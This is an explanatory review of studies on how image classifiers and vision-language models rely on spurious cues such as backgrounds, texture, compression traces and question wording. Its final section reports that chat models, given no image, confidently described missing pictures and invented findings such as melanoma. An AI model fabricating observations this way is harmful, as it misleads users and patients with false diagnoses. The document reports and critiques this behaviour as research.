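In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and pasted the objects onto new backgrounds. One set of composites uses backgrounds from other pictures of the same class, and another uses backgrounds from random classes. Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

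Five networks trained on ImageNet lost between 6.0 and 13.6 percentage points of accuracy when the background came from a random class. The network least accurate on ImageNet lost the most, and the most accurate lost 7.8 points. Across the networks compared, the more accurate ones were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but a wrong background misled them less.

Xiao and colleagues found that adding more pictures of the same kind raised overall accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged, even when the largest training set was 16 times the smallest. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet had a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for one trained only on pictures from the nine classes. Training with finer categories explained little of this difference. Including pictures of other kinds of object may explain more, but the team left the question open. Training on composites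 with random backgrounds almost closed the gap.

"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" reports that 87.5% of the objects could be paired with some background that made the network answer with the background's class. This figure comes from a search for the worst background, so it does not measure how often ordinary photographs mislead a network.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested different degrees of mismatch between object and background. They placed objects on 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the object classes by their distance from the class that originally appeared on each background. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the most distant, and all 35 models declined, including the vision-language model CLIP.

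The result depends on the distance measure. Bersch and colleagues used the similarity between the weights that trained classifiers assign to each class. Distances based on word meanings gave quite different curves. Recognition even became easier as the distance grew for some backgrounds, more often scenes with signs of human activity.

One transformer misclassified some images even though many small regions of the image still pointed to the correct object. Using the evidence from these regions to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, measured on the same images the team had used to develop the method. But most of the additional errors at large distances were on images where few regions pointed to the correct object.

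### Harmful features in 233 ImageNet classes

Swapping a whole background doesn't show which part of it affects the prediction. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched for specific features and called one *harmful* if it can make a network predict a class when the object is absent. For example, a feeder with no bird at it can make a network predict "hummingbird".

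Their method splits a network's score for class $k$ into contributions from different visual patterns:

$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x).$$

The patterns come from principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the network's features vary among training images of the class. For each pattern, a person looks at the five training images with the largest contribution $\alpha_l$ and at an artificial image made by altering a plain grey picture to increase $\alpha_l$. If the artificial image shows a feeder and no bird, the network has probably learned the feeder as a sign of a hummingbird.

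One person inspected ten patterns for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% showed part of one.

The team then collected real photographs that contained a feature but not its object. Four ImageNet networks classified feeders as hummingbirds, sometimes even when bees were on them.

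To repair a network, Neuhaus and colleagues subtract the positive contributions of the spurious patterns:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \text{spurious}} \max(\alpha_l(x), 0).$$

Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 6 for "bee", and the feeder contributes 5 of the 9. Subtracting that contribution lowers the hummingbird score to 4, so the answer becomes "bee". This correction requires no retraining and hardly changes accuracy on the standard test.

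The count of 233 classes is probably too low. The search began with a single network and covered only ten patterns per class. It also required the network's attention to lie mostly off the object, so it would miss a cue such as the colour of a dog's fur.

### The dispute over texture

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues created pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly identified them by texture, which led many researchers to conclude that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. An animal's fur is part of the animal, so its texture is not spurious in the way a feeder is. But a classifier that used only texture could fail on a drawing or a statue.

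In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the design of that experiment. The texture often carried over parts of the original object's outline, and it filled the background as well as the object, which strengthened its signal. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Their alternative is to suppress one feature at a time and measure the loss in accuracy. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. These are the shares of original accuracy that remained:

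| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact, but the basic ResNet-50 still lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid, so it needs more than texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shapes, such as the parts of an object.

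Comparing the 28% with the 80% is less fair. By the team's measures, a smoothing filter with nearly the same settings leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves only about 18% of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy much more. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces.

The two experiments also measure different things. Mixed pictures show which feature a network follows when two conflict, and suppression shows how much its accuracy depends on each one. A network could follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still need local shape to classify ordinary photographs.

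Training seems to matter more than size here. The two ResNet-50s have the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), but modern training more than doubled the accuracy retained on the 6 × 6 grid. CLIP came closest to human performance and retained more accuracy than a ViT with the same number of parameters. However, some modern training methods resemble the edits used in the test, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar images.

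### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. During training, an image and its own caption should get similar lists, while an image and another image's caption should get dissimilar ones. To classify an image $x$, a developer writes a prompt $t_c$ for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and the model picks the most similar one:

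$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

Here $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the image and text networks, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model gets no further training on the task.

Spurious features can still affect the answer. If web pictures with "truck" in the caption often show countryside, the prompt's list may partly represent countryside. In an invented example, the first number represents the vehicle and the second the scene. The truck prompt is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the sedan prompt is $(-0.8, -0.6)$, and a picture of a truck in a city is $(0.5, -0.87)$. The similarity to the truck prompt is

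$$0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.87 \times 0.6 \approx -0.12,$$

and to the sedan prompt it is 0.12. The model therefore answers "sedan", although the vehicle number on its own points to a truck.

### What 194 models show about size

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models of this kind, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, gender is the cue for hair colour. UrbanCars contains composite pictures of urban and country cars, with two cues for the type of car. One is whether the scene is urban or rural, and the other is an object next to the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

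They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were usually more accurate on ImageNet, but size had almost no relation to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% scored 31.2% and 86.4% on the worst UrbanCars group, so a developer who chooses by ImageNet accuracy could get a model that does poorly on that group.

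Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model gained 2.6 points on average on ImageNet and lost 4.2 on the worst UrbanCars group. These averages come from 26 pairs in 11 sets of matched models, and the same model often appears in several pairs. Splitting the UrbanCars result by training data gives:

| Training data | Pairs | Average change with size |
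|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, CommonCrawl-2.5B, DataComp-1B | 15 | +4 points |
| WebLI-10B | 9 | −15 points |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 2 | −20 points |

The average loss of 4.2 points therefore isn't a general effect of size. Even among models trained on the same dataset, accuracy can rise or fall as size increases. Four models trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. Most of the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.4, which would fit groups of about 250 images and a standard error of around 3 points. Sampling error alone could hardly produce swings of more than 20 points.

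The prompts may explain some of the variation. A model that classifies 70% of country cars as urban, whatever their surroundings, has a worst-group accuracy of at most 30%, even though neither cue affects its answers. Developers can correct this preference for one class by adjusting a threshold, but zero-shot testing uses the similarities between image and prompt without adjustment. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 prompt templates, the correlation with size rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

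Splitting the results by which cues conflicted with the car gives better evidence that the cues matter. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues matched the car and 0.49 when only the scene conflicted. It fell to 0.25 when only the nearby object conflicted and to 0.16 when both did. Larger models therefore still tended to do better on cars in the wrong scene, but this advantage was much weaker when a misleading object was next to the car.

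UrbanCars differs from CelebA in the location of its cues as well as their number. Its pictures are composites with cues outside the car, while gender, the cue in CelebA, is visible in the face. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, suggest that this location matters. They report that background regions match the class prompt better than the object does on UrbanCars and Waterbirds, but not on CelebA.

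That comparison is partly circular. On datasets where they expected a background cue, they assumed that the object was the segment that matched the prompt less well, and on CelebA they reversed the rule. Better evidence comes from blacking out everything outside the chosen segment. This raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 82.5% of its original value, which would be unlikely if the method had usually kept the background and removed the car. On ImageNet-9, the nine-class set from the background study, the same procedure reduced worst-group accuracy by 70%.

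### Whether better data explains the differences

Worst-group accuracy remained more clearly related to data size than to model size. Sarridis and colleagues also emphasise data quality. Models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap to curation.

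Their other averages make this doubtful:

| Training data | Filtered? | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool-13M | No | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool-128M | No | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool-1B | No | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-12.8B | No | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| DataComp-1B | Yes | 77.3% | 62.0% |

Filtering a billion images raised ImageNet accuracy by 23 points but left worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars unchanged. Going from 1 billion to 12.8 billion unfiltered images didn't improve it either. Much of the earlier rise may come from learning to recognise cars, since a model with 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet recognises very little. These averages also mix network designs, so they don't isolate the effect of the data. In seven sets of models matched for design, models trained on larger and curated datasets tended to do better, but the result varied with the network.

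### The case that scale does help

CelebA provides the best evidence that scale helps. Eleven models in the SigLIP family, which are trained on captioned images much as CLIP is, averaged 87.0% accuracy on the worst group without any training on CelebA. Luo and colleagues list 44.6% for standard training and 85.7% for their own repair. Zero-shot models do not learn from CelebA's shortage of blond men, only from the associations in their web data, which may be weaker.

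When researchers enlarged a network but kept CelebA's biased training images, accuracy on the worst group fell. Moving to a vision-language model also changes the training data, and broader data can include counterexamples that a small collection lacks. Fang and others make this argument in the title of their 2022 study, *Data determines distributional robustness in contrastive language image pre-training (CLIP)*, which Sarridis and colleagues cite.

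CLIP's results on shuffled pictures and the smaller background gaps of more accurate ImageNet networks also suggest that better models can rely less on a spurious cue. But CLIP, like the other 34 models, still became less accurate as backgrounds grew more distant from the object. Broad training can reduce reliance on a cue without removing it, and how much it helps varies between tasks.

### Traces of the camera

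Larger datasets can also contain cues that people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. Photographers use different settings for different subjects, so traces of the settings can help a model guess the subject. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

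To measure reliance on compression, the team classified each test image by finding the most similar labelled images. In one version of the test, labelled images of the correct class had the same compression settings as the test image, while in the other, labelled images of the wrong classes did. A large difference in accuracy between the two versions means that compression affects which images the model treats as similar.

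Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, were more sensitive to compression settings than networks trained on the standard version. The settings are also slightly more closely associated with the categories in the larger set, at 0.067 compared with 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. That could explain the greater sensitivity, but the training methods also differed a little, so the team tested the explanation directly. They recompressed the standard ImageNet images and varied how often a category had its own setting. As the link between category and setting became stronger, the networks relied more on compression and did worse on ordinary images.

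The LAION experiment used three training sets of 6.4 million images each, which differed in how strongly camera settings were associated with subjects. The camera interfered most with recognising the content when this association was strongest. Because the sets were the same size, the differences in reliance on camera settings, at least in this experiment, came from the strength of the association rather than the number of images.

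Blurring images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training reduced this reliance. These changes raised a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. Separately, the team added a layer to already trained models and trained it to hide the compression settings. The layer also made the models less sensitive to other traces, including those left by the camera. However, sensitivity to such traces seems to help models detect AI-generated images.

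### Chat models that describe missing images

Chat models that accept pictures can take cues from the question as well as from the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models need the image by asking them 200 questions about pictures, in 20 subject areas, without supplying the pictures. The models included versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing picture more than 60% of the time. Models released since then may behave differently.

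When asked medical questions about missing images, Gemini 3 Pro often invented serious findings, including melanoma for a skin photograph. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message. The study, a preprint from March 2026, had not yet gone through peer review, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

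Describing a missing picture doesn't prove that a model ignores pictures it does receive. To examine that, Asadi and colleagues compared scores on standard tests with and without the images. Their counts of correct answers give these accuracies, with the score without images first:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% → 61.5% | 44.9% → 63.5% | 32.1% → 68.8% |
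| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% → 65.5% | 49.2% → 65.9% | 37.9% → 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% → 76.0% | 49.6% → 68.0% | 44.6% → 81.0% |

Asadi and colleagues say that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. The table contradicts this for Gemini 3 Pro on both medical and microscopy questions. Asadi and colleagues also report that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, but that share includes correct guesses. They describe these tests as having four or five answer options, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%. Subtracting 20 points for guessing from GPT-5.1's MicroVQA scores with and without images lowers the share it kept from 71% to 57%.

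The table also contains some evidence of progress. Images added between 16 and 19 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and between 36 and 40 points to Gemini 3 Pro's. Part of this difference could come from the newer model declining to answer more often when an image was missing, which would lower its scores without images. But its scores with images were also higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The questions clearly contain cues to the answers. The team trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the chat models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average, without access to the X-rays.

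Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of each test, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower score may understate how well the model interprets microscope images, because the filter also removes questions that models guessed correctly and leaves questions whose wording may point to a wrong answer. The score is below the 20% expected from guessing, so the model may sometimes follow the misleading wording even when it has the picture. Keeping the question and swapping the picture for one with a different correct answer would test this directly.
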